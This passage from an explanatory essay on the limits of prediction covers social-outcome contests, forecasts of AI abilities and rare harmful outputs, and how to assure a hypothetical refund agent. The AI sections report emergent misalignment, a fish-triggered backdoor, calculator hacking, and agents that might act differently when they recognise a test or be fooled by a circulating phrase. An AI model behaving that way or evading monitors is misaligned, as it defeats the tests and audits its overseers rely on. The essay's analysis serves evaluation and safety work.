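For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average of the training data. The complicated models also improved on a single-variable regression by a median of only 0.01. The gap was larger for height, where a regression on sex alone scored 0.33 and the best model 0.62, but adding one more variable, the child's height percentile at age 9, raised the regression to 0.62 as well.

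Targets that change slowly are easy to forecast from their own past. *Predictability of Complex Systems* reports that forecasts of a scientist's h-index, a measure of how often other papers cite their work, seem accurate mainly because the index is cumulative. In the contest, coarser outcomes were also slightly easier to predict. Scales that combine several survey answers had a median score of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes.

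A Dutch contest called PreFer tested prediction with much larger datasets. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They used a survey, and 12 teams also used government registers covering the whole population. The contest scored forecasts by F1, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and combines the share of actual parents that a model identifies with the share of its positive forecasts that come true.

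| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| F1 for forecasting a child for everyone | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| F1 for a simple model with age, family and education | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1 for a simple model with stated intentions only | 0.64 | no data on intentions |
| F1 for the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
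| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Sivak and colleagues point out that the best models scored three times as high as the simple demographic model. That comparison overstates how good the best models are, because the shares in the table imply that the demographic model scores lower than a forecast that everyone will have a child. The demographic model forecast a child only when the probability was above 50%, which was rare, while the teams could choose their own threshold. The model that uses only people's stated intentions is a better baseline, and only 38% of the survey submissions beat it.

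The result for intentions is also relevant to Salganik's doubts about adding variables. The registers don't cover whether and when people want children, but this information was more useful than thousands of other facts. Performance dropped substantially when Sivak and colleagues removed it from two of the models.

Adding more people to the training data helped much less. The best register model scored 0.50 when trained on a sample as small as the survey's and 0.59 when trained on 4 million people, with most of the improvement coming from the first 100,000. Two new methods, a transformer trained on life histories and a language model adapted to the same data, did no better, both scoring 0.57. Adding different information did help. When Sivak and colleagues gave the survey model the register model's forecasts as an extra variable, the survey model's score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people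 for whom both were available.

To estimate the ceiling, they simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions determine who tries to have a child. Chance decides the month of conception, whether the pregnancy succeeds and whether contraception fails, with rates mostly from medical research. A model trained on this population makes errors only because of chance. The ceiling depends on whether contraceptive failure causes 1% or 17% of births, but even the lowest estimate for the survey, 0.86, is well above the best score in the contest.

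This ceiling also depends on what data the forecaster has. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge that genetic or health data might predict some of what they treat as chance. But they leave out job losses, separations and other events that also affect births, so the true ceiling for a forecaster with the available data could be lower.

Some life outcomes are more predictable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites a score of 0.53 for the hourly wages of people in their 40s and high accuracy in predicting which students drop out. It concludes that the Fragile Families Challenge does not show life outcomes to be inherently unpredictable. The Challenge does support the narrower claim that forecasts from typically available data will probably be inaccurate, especially for young and marginalised people. Newer methods may change this. For example, in *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) adapted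 a 24-billion-parameter language model to survey data so that knowledge from its earlier training could supplement a small sample.

### Designing a contest that could support a negative claim

An organiser who wants a failure to count as evidence should first specify the claim, including the target, the information predictors may use, the time horizon and the score that would refute it. Without that threshold, one reader can call a score of 0.2 a success and another a failure. The organiser should also choose a strong baseline in advance, because PreFer's results look very different depending on which simple model they are compared with.

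Next, the organisers can plant positive controls, which are patterns that the teams should be able to find. They can use a formula to compute an artificial outcome from each family's real variables, then add random noise. Because they know the formula and the amount of noise, they know the best possible score. They give the artificial outcome an ordinary-looking name and ask the teams to predict it along with the real ones. If the best possible score is 0.5 and nobody gets above 0.1, a score of 0.1 on a real outcome is little evidence of whether that outcome is predictable.

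The planted patterns should vary. Some could depend on a few variables, some on small contributions from hundreds, and some on combinations of variables, as XOR does. An outcome that is pure noise is also useful, because if a team predicts it well, the answers have probably leaked. Young's paper shows the value of both kinds of control. His test looks for uncertainty that more of the same data cannot reduce. He tried it on two artificial problems, one with such uncertainty and one without, and it gave the right answer in all ten runs on each.

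Positive controls show only how often teams find patterns similar to the planted ones, and nobody knows what kind of pattern, if any, the real outcome contains. No team would find a pattern computed with a secret key, like the shop's pseudorandom function.

After the contest, the organisers should retrain the best models on samples of different sizes and plot the error. Suppose the squared error, as a share of the baseline's, is 0.90 with 500 cases, 0.85 with 1,000 and 0.825 with 2,000. Each doubling halves the remaining improvement, so the error would level off at 0.80, and more cases would raise the score (one minus this share) from 0.175 to at most 0.20. This extrapolation assumes that the pattern continues, and it applies only to the modelling method tested. The organisers should also plot the error as they add kinds of information, such as school records or a survey at age 12. If the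 error is flat in the first graph but still falling in the second, the predictions were limited by the information collected about each case rather than by the outcome being inherently unpredictable.

The number of teams matters less than how independent they are. If 160 teams each have an independent 5% chance of finding a good predictor, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁶⁰, or 99.97%. If their methods are so similar that they amount to only eight independent attempts, the chance is 34%. Organisers can encourage variety by recruiting from different fields, as the Fragile Families Challenge did, and by giving some teams more time, more computing power or prepared data.

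Finally, the organisers should decide in advance when the contest ends and how many attempts each team gets. Otherwise someone who expects failure can stop the contest early, and someone who expects success can continue it until a predictor succeeds by luck. If a worthless predictor has a 1% chance of reaching the required score by luck, there is an 80% chance that at least one of 160 independent worthless submissions will reach it. PreFer allowed five submissions per participant for the survey and one per team for the registers. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of their families, and plan to run their final procedure once on the other half.

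### How much a failure should change the odds

Suppose the organisers of a contest to predict school grades plant 40 artificial outcomes. The best possible score is 0.5 for 20 of them and 0.3 for the other 20. The organisers decide that a team has found the pattern in an outcome if the team scores above 0.2 on it. The teams find 18 of the stronger patterns and six of the weaker ones, but no team scores above 0.2 on the real grades.

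Suppose that, before a contest, the odds are even that a predictor capable of scoring 0.5 exists. If it exists, the teams have a 90% chance of finding it, and if it doesn't, no team can score above 0.2. In 100 such contests, the predictor would exist in 50, and the teams would find it in 45 of those. The remaining 55 contests would fail, and the predictor would exist in five of them. A failed contest therefore lowers the probability that the predictor exists from 50% to about 9%.

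A failed contest is much weaker evidence against a predictor capable of 0.3. The teams find this predictor in 15 of the 50 contests where it exists and miss it in 35. They also fail in the 50 contests where it doesn't exist, so it exists in 35 of the 85 failed contests. A failure therefore lowers the probability that the predictor exists only from 50% to about 41%.

In general, if *p* is the probability beforehand and *d* is the chance that the contest would find an existing predictor, the probability after a failure is

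*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

| Chance of finding an existing predictor | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 41% | 86% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |

Twenty planted patterns give only a rough estimate of *d*. If 18 of the 20 are found, the 95% confidence interval for *d* extends down to 68%. At that rate, the probability after a failure would be 24% instead of 9%. More planted patterns would narrow the interval.

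Repeated failures add up only if the contests are independent. Suppose each of seven independent contests has a 30% chance of turning up a predictor if one exists. If all seven fail, that is slightly stronger evidence against a predictor than the failure of a single contest with a 90% chance. If the seven contests use the same families and methods, the last six might add hardly anything to the first.

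The philosopher Deborah Mayo's related idea does not require a starting probability. In her account, passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that it would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Here the claim is that no good predictor exists, which finding one would disprove. Severity depends on the exact claim as well as the test. The contest on grades is a severe test of the claim that no predictor scores 0.5, because the teams found 90% of the planted patterns of that strength. It is a poor test of the claim that no predictor scores 0.3. Both conclusions apply only to patterns like the planted ones, but people who disagree about the starting odds can accept them.

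The closest thing to a positive control for the Fragile Families Challenge itself is height. Cantrell and colleagues reached 0.62 when predicting height with data on 2,121 families, as many as the teams had for training, so a sample of that size is large enough to reveal a strong pattern that depends on two variables. If anything in the survey predicted grades as simply as sex and earlier height predict later height, the 160 teams would almost certainly have found it. But they could all have missed a predictor that combines weak signals from hundreds of variables, and the height result is not evidence against that.

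## Attempts to predict the behaviour of AI models

Unlike the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge, someone forecasting an AI model's behaviour can train a smaller model first, run the finished model many times and read its weights. These forecasts have been accurate for some targets and inaccurate for others.

### Abilities of models not yet trained

Before training a large model, developers want to know what it will be able to do. They can forecast its loss, the average penalty for its predictions of the next word, because loss falls smoothly as they use more computing for training. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing, according to its 2023 technical report.

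Abilities such as arithmetic seemed harder to predict. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost no arithmetic problems right, but accuracy jumped at 13 billion.

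Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the reported jumps in language models' abilities came from the choice of metric. More than 92% of the apparent cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved two metrics that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers gave partial credit in arithmetic, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size.

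If a task succeeds only when all ten of its steps succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the task succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

| *p* | Average number of correct steps | Whole task succeeds | Chance of no success in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% | about 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% | about 0 |

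A developer who tests each model on 100 whole tasks could easily see scores of zero, zero, 3%, 11% and 35%, and call the ability emergent. If the developer also records the steps, they will see steady progress in *p*, the success rate per step, and can forecast the whole-task score by extrapolating *p* and raising it to the tenth power. However, a small error in *p* can greatly change the forecast. If the forecast for *p* is 0.9 and the true value is between 0.88 and 0.92, the whole-task score could be anything from 28% to 43%.

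The reply removed one argument for unpredictability, but it did not show that abilities are predictable. Success on single steps may also jump as models grow, and a user usually needs the whole task done. Partial credit would not have helped predict one result in the GPT-4 report. Earlier models had got worse with size on a test of judging a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

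Results from 2025 are similarly mixed. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues trained small models with about 1% of the computing needed for two larger ones, and used them to predict the larger models' accuracy to within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests. On four other tests, their predictions were off by about seven points on average. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

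People can also forecast benchmark scores by judgement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the best scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

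This evidence supports only a narrow claim of unpredictability. A forecaster who knows only that the small models all fail the whole task has no way to predict when larger ones will start to succeed, because a score of zero is compatible with many values of *p*. For some abilities, a forecaster who also has the scores on single steps can make that prediction.

### Whether a model will get a question right

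Once a model has been trained, a forecaster can try to predict its answer to a single question. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 judgements from people who learned whether a system had answered one question correctly and then predicted whether it would get another right. When mistakes counted heavily, stronger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a few good answers led people to trust them on too many other questions.

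Trained predictors do better. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering a question, how likely they were to get it right. These forecasts were good on familiar kinds of question and partly carried over to new kinds, although the probabilities were less accurate there. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* rates how much knowledge and reasoning each question demands, and a predictor that uses these ratings also works on unfamiliar tests.

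A model may also be able to predict features of its own answers. Owain Evans, who leads the safety non-profit Truthful AI, described an experiment to Filan (2025) in which researchers asked models questions such as whether they would continue a random series of digits with an odd or an even number. The models were very bad at this until the researchers fine-tuned them, or briefly trained the finished models further. The researchers fine-tuned them on six kinds of task and tested them on six others. A fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same records of that behaviour.

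A few thousand examples reduced the initial failure, so it was learning error. Anyone who knows only the question and the model will still make some errors, because the answer can vary from run to run. Vafa and colleagues' results support the claim that people who have seen a few of a model's answers predict its other answers poorly. This matters for how people use chatbots, but it is little evidence of what a trained predictor could do.

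### From a small test to millions of users

A model that behaves well in 1,000 tests may still misbehave when millions of people use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to extrapolate from the small test to the large deployment. They estimated the probability that each prompt would lead to harmful output, even if that was one in a million, rather than recording only whether it did. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities grew as they tried more prompts.

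Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of producing harmful output, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. One prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of at least 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 at least 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. Ordinary testing would probably have found no harmful output among the first 1,000 prompts.

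Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. This margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean a risk anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, but the forecast is still much more informative than a clean test result. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole test set.

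All this assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source. Evans gave 80,000 Hours an example where this would matter. His team trained a model on recipes that included something poisonous if they contained fish or seafood and were otherwise normal. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. If none of the test prompts mentions the sea, they may give no sign of this behaviour, and a trend fitted to them will miss it. The failure supports a claim about prediction from one information set, which is that a sample can't reveal behaviour triggered by something absent from it.

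OpenAI has tried to predict how a model will behave after release by testing it on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had had with an earlier model, replaced the last reply with one from the new model, and measured how often various kinds of misbehaviour occurred. They compared these rates with the rates after release. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

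A forecast of no change would probably also correlate well with the results, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every release. Williams and colleagues preregistered a comparison with this baseline for GPT-5.4, and their method did not beat it overall. The method was more accurate than the baseline for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine.

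The study's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a kind of cheating. The researchers predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and traced most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real product. Without these differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even the worst miss was therefore mostly learning error, which engineers may be able to reduce. The study is evidence against the claim that nobody can forecast rates of known misbehaviour before release.

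### The surprise of emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It sometimes advised a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills, and it invited leading Nazis to an imaginary dinner party. About 6% of replies were malicious on a set of questions chosen in advance, and about 20% on a set where the effect was strongest. The team called this emergent misalignment. According to Evans, they found it by accident while testing whether models can describe their own behaviour.

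The team had also checked whether other researchers would have foreseen the result. It showed them a list of possible findings that included the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. Evans told 80,000 Hours that people in this "little survey" did not expect the result, and that he knew of no theory that had predicted it.

The survey supports the claim that those researchers could not foresee this effect from their general knowledge of language models. It informally tested people's intuitions, and nobody had yet had a reason to develop a better method. Within 18 months, Li, Dai and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), examined the model before fine-tuning and forecast which prompts would bring out the misbehaviour.

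Researchers ran the original model on the harmful training examples and on 822 ordinary user prompts, and recorded its internal activity as lists of numbers. They then measured how far each prompt's list was from the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance perfectly predicted how the answers ranked. For the models before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

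The figure of −0.73 probably overstates the method's accuracy for single prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts. They also reported the result from whichever layer worked best for each model. A forecaster would not know that layer beforehand, although many other layers worked too. The method ranks prompts but does not predict how misaligned the model will become.

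*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that a model's size and initial alignment help to predict how susceptible it is to misalignment. Models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, but the correlation of −0.60 leaves almost two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Details of the training data also have large effects. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, misalignment fell by about half on average. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but most of this recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data.

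Misalignment is also a poorly defined target for prediction. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the measured rate of misalignment depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of prompts, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways. As with emergent abilities, someone who forecasts a single rate may be surprised by a change that more detailed measurements would have revealed.

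### A formula for when a chatbot turns harmful

On 8 October 2026, the journal *Patterns* published a formula by two physicists at George Washington University for the point at which a chatbot's output turns from acceptable to harmful. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) had presented the idea in February. The idea concerns attention, the operation a language model uses to weigh earlier words.

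The model represents every phrase as a list of numbers. Let *P* be the list for the prompt, *B* the average for some acceptable answers and *D* the average for some harmful ones. The product *P*·*B* multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it tends to be large when the lists are similar. For a single prompt, the number of acceptable outputs before the first harmful one is

*n*\* = *u*(*P*·*B* − *P*·*D*) / [*v*(*B*·*D* − *B*·*B*)],

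rounded up to a whole number. The weights *u* and *v* reflect how much attention the model pays to the prompt and to its own acceptable outputs. The top of the fraction is the head start that the prompt gives to acceptable answers. The bottom is how far each acceptable output pushes the next one towards harm. If the head start is 0.5 and each output pushes by 0.2, the ratio is 2.5 and the model turns harmful after three acceptable outputs. If the prompt already favours harm, it turns at once. If the prompt favours acceptable answers and each one reinforces the next, it never turns.

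The switch does not depend on chance. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) notes that it happens even when the model always picks the most likely word, so an exact copy of the model would forecast it perfectly. The formula is still useful because it needs only a few multiplications.

The February paper tested the formula on six small models with 124 million to 410 million parameters, including GPT-2. The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, and both mistakes involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat". Johnson and Huo calculate that such a result would be very unlikely if the formula were no better than tossing a coin. But the models turned harmful immediately in 13 cases, so always forecasting that would have been right 13 times. At best, the formula and this baseline differed in three cases, and the formula was right in all three. If they were equally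 accurate, that would happen one time in eight. The 18 cases also came from only three prompts, each given to six similar models.

Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports that 19 of 21 forecasts on seven models were correct in the published version, while Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* gives 18 of 19. The second count probably leaves out two borderline cases, as one of the February figures did.

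Nobody outside the companies can test the formula on the leading commercial models, because it requires the models' internal numbers. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in UA.News' *Physicists propose formula to detect undesirable AI responses*, objected that it reduces a complex system to one small component and ignores safety training. Johnson replied that advanced systems work on the same principles. That may be true of attention, but Johnson and Huo write in their paper that safety training can move acceptable and harmful answers far enough apart to prevent the model from switching between them. The formula is therefore slight evidence that people can forecast when a small model will turn harmful, but it is not evidence either way about today's chatbots.

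### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have misjudged the progress of AI as a whole, which might be expected to be easier to predict than a single model's behaviour because it is less detailed. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

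| Target | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
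| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Errors that lean one way are a sign of learning error. The best possible forecast of a number is its average given the available information, and outcomes fall above and below that average in a way that balances out. If a forecaster's results keep coming in too high, adding a constant to every forecast would make them more accurate, so the original forecasts were not the best possible ones. In symbols, with *e* for the result minus the forecast,

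average of *e*² = (average of *e*)² + variance of *e*.

A constant correction removes the first term on the right. The forecasts for FrontierMath, OSWorld and Cybench were too low by 0.7, 12.6 and 20 points, an average of 11.1. The square of that average, 123, is about two-thirds of the average squared error of 186. Raising every forecast by 11.1 points would have removed that two-thirds, but nobody knew the right correction in advance.

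This argument works only if the forecasts' errors are independent. If a single unforeseeable discovery had sped up all of AI in 2025, every forecast in Todd's table would be too low, even if each had been the best possible at the time. Even a thousand such errors would then be evidence of only one surprise. Ruling this out requires similar errors from other periods, or signs that people overlooked information they already had.

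Progress in language models also surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey of 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones from six years earlier, and judged the forecasts "just right" overall.

The evidence that forecasters overlooked information is stronger. Todd names two mistakes in his own early forecasts. He often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and a faster one that had begun in 2024, but the faster one continued. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a gain of two points rather than a doubling, which at the same pace would lead to 8% and then 16%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. The survey in Epoch AI's comparison had a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, which was almost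 exactly right. Yet in August 2025 Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the others on his forecasting panel expected less.

Many forecasters were also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini describes asking readers for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them. This overconfidence is also learning error, because a forecaster who knows that something is hard to predict can give a wider range.

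Todd's results therefore support the claim that most forecasters, using the methods they had in 2025, could not predict the pace of AI progress accurately, but not the claim that nobody could. How much error would remain after these corrections is unknown. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* proposes a test for forecasts of world events in general. AI forecasters are approaching the accuracy of the best humans, and within a year or two they will either level off near that point or go well beyond it. The essay gives about a 70% chance that they will go beyond it. If they do, the best human forecasts contained learning error that nobody had been able to measure. If they level off, the limit might come from the events themselves or from the news and statistics that human and AI forecasters share.

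## Evaluation, assurance and liability when prediction fails

An evaluator has to decide whether to approve an AI system before knowing how accurate forecasts of its behaviour might become. Suppose the online shop asks an evaluator whether its refund agent is safe to use, and the evaluator has four findings about how predictable the agent is.

| Kind of result | Finding | The evaluator may conclude | But not |
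|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem about a class | No algorithm can tell for every program whether it ever overpays | No product can certify every program | That nobody can certify this agent |
| Conditional proof | If a certain cipher is secure, customers can't predict which requests go to a human checker | Fraudsters can't plan around the checks while the cipher holds | That the checks stay secret if someone breaks the cipher |
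| Measured error floor | Two runs on the same request reach the same decision 98% of the time | No forecast from the request alone is right more than 99% of the time | That the limit applies to someone who also has the random seed |
| Failed contest | Fifty testers tried to trick the agent into an improper refund, and all failed | Such a trick is less likely to exist, if the testers found most of the weaknesses that the shop had planted | That no such trick exists |

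How much proof the evaluator needs depends on whether unpredictability is a danger or a protection. If it is a danger, the evaluator can treat the agent as unpredictable until someone produces a predictor that works. The shop's secret selection of requests for checking is a protection, so the evaluator needs much stronger evidence that it is unpredictable. A few failed attempts to guess the selection would show little about what a cleverer fraudster could do.

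### Limiting the harm

Forecasts of a system's individual actions can be accurate overall and still miss every improper refund, so accurate forecasts don't make the system safe. A shop that uses the system doesn't need such forecasts if it knows that its total losses will be small. Those losses can't exceed the number of requests, times the share that go wrong, times the most that one mistake can cost, and the shop can limit each of these separately.

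Call it a breach when the agent pays someone who isn't entitled to a refund. The payment software rejects every amount above $200, so a breach costs at most $200. To limit the share of breaches, testers draw 3,000 requests at random from the kind the agent will face, and find no breach. If the true breach rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

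For a rate of 0.1%, the chance is just under 5%, and for higher rates it is smaller. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. In general, *n* clean tests give a 95% upper limit on the rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

At 10,000 requests a month, a rate of 0.1% means ten breaches, so the expected loss is below about $2,000 a month.

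| Tests without a breach | Breach rate is below | Expected monthly loss is below |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $200 |

A single month can be worse than the average. With a breach rate of exactly 0.1%, in about one month out of 20 the shop would have more than 15 breaches, each costing up to $200.

The calculation depends heavily on the cap. Without it, if one request in 10,000 led the agent to pay out $1 million, testers running 3,000 tests would miss the problem about 74% of the time, and the shop would lose an average of $1 million a month. With the cap but no tests, the shop could lose at most $2 million a month, even if every request led to a breach.

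If the testers find one breach, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The shop may prefer to repair the agent and test again, but it can't repeat this until a test comes out clean and then report only that test. If every version had a breach rate of 0.1%, each would have a 5% chance of a clean test, and the shop would more likely than not get one within 14 attempts.

### When the tests no longer match the use

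Suppose a phrase that fools the agent spreads online after the tests, and 1% of requests now contain it. The tests contained no such requests, so they did not measure how often the phrase works. If it always works, the breach rate could reach 1.1% and the expected loss $22,000 a month. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that tests predict reliability only if they are statistically representative of real use. They add that nobody knows how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

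Repetitive tests cause a similar problem. If the testers wrote 300 requests and made ten slightly different copies of each, the 3,000 tests might provide little more evidence than 300 different ones, and the limit would be closer to 1%.

A change to the model also makes the old result unreliable. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They think the only way to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. The shop can easily run its 3,000 requests again on a new version, provided that nobody used those requests to adjust it, which would make them training data.

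The agent might also behave differently when it recognises a test. It could then pass all 3,000 tests and still approve improper refunds for real customers. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the formula holds only if the agent treats a test like any other request.

The shop can check real decisions instead. Suppose it uses a secret key to select 5% of approved refunds, staff check these immediately, and the shop stops the agent as soon as they find a breach. Each breach then has a 5% chance of being caught. On average, the agent commits 20 breaches before it is stopped, including the one that is caught, and these cost the shop at most $4,000. The chance of missing 59 breaches in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the shop can be 95% confident of losing no more than $11,800 before it stops the agent.

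This limit holds for any mix of requests and any version of the model, even an adversarial one, provided that the agent can't predict which refunds staff will check and that staff recognise a breach when they see one. The agent handles about 333 requests a day, so each day of delay in checking could cost the shop up to another $67,000.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

The acceptable failure rate for a system depends on how much harm each failure does. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They consider this reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

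In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such rare failures. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing.

| Copies on test at once | Expected time until the first failure |
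|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

By the rule used for the refund agent, 95% confidence would require three times as long with no failure at all.

Littlewood and Strigini asked a slightly different question: after *t*₀ hours without a failure, how likely is a program to survive another *t* hours? For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive

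P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. If we count requests instead of hours, the refund agent's 3,000 clean tests give it only a 23% chance (3,000/13,000) of getting through its first month without a breach. For a 95% chance, the shop would need 190,000 clean tests. An observer who starts with a more favourable opinion of the agent will calculate a higher chance, but most of the confidence then comes from that opinion rather than from the tests.

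Removing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause failures most often appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which the average time between failures increased less than fourfold while total testing time increased almost twelvefold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had fallen steadily as its first six bugs were removed. On that trend, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after engineers removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

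Testing is more practical for systems that act rarely and run quickly. If a program handles one input a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. They doubt that many real systems qualify, since systems that act rarely usually need more time per input, and someone also has to check each answer. For an AI agent, checking the answers can be the larger problem. If a person needs a minute to judge each refund decision, three million tests would take about 25 years of full-time work.

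#### Adding a second checker

Engineers often protect against hardware faults by installing several copies of a part. The equivalent for software is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, Butler and Finelli calculate that the probability of two failing together is about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the probability could be up to about 1% per hour.

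Testing whether the versions fail independently requires observing how often they fail together, but joint failures are as rare as the failures that made testing impossible in the first place. In an experiment with less reliable programs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another.

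The shop would have the same problem if it used a second language model to review the agent's decisions. Two models that each miss one improper request in 1,000 would both miss the same request only one time in a million if their misses were independent. They may not be, because the models may have learned from much the same text, and one phrase might fool both. To show that the pair misses only one in a million, the shop would have to test them together on about three million improper requests without a miss.

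#### What has changed since

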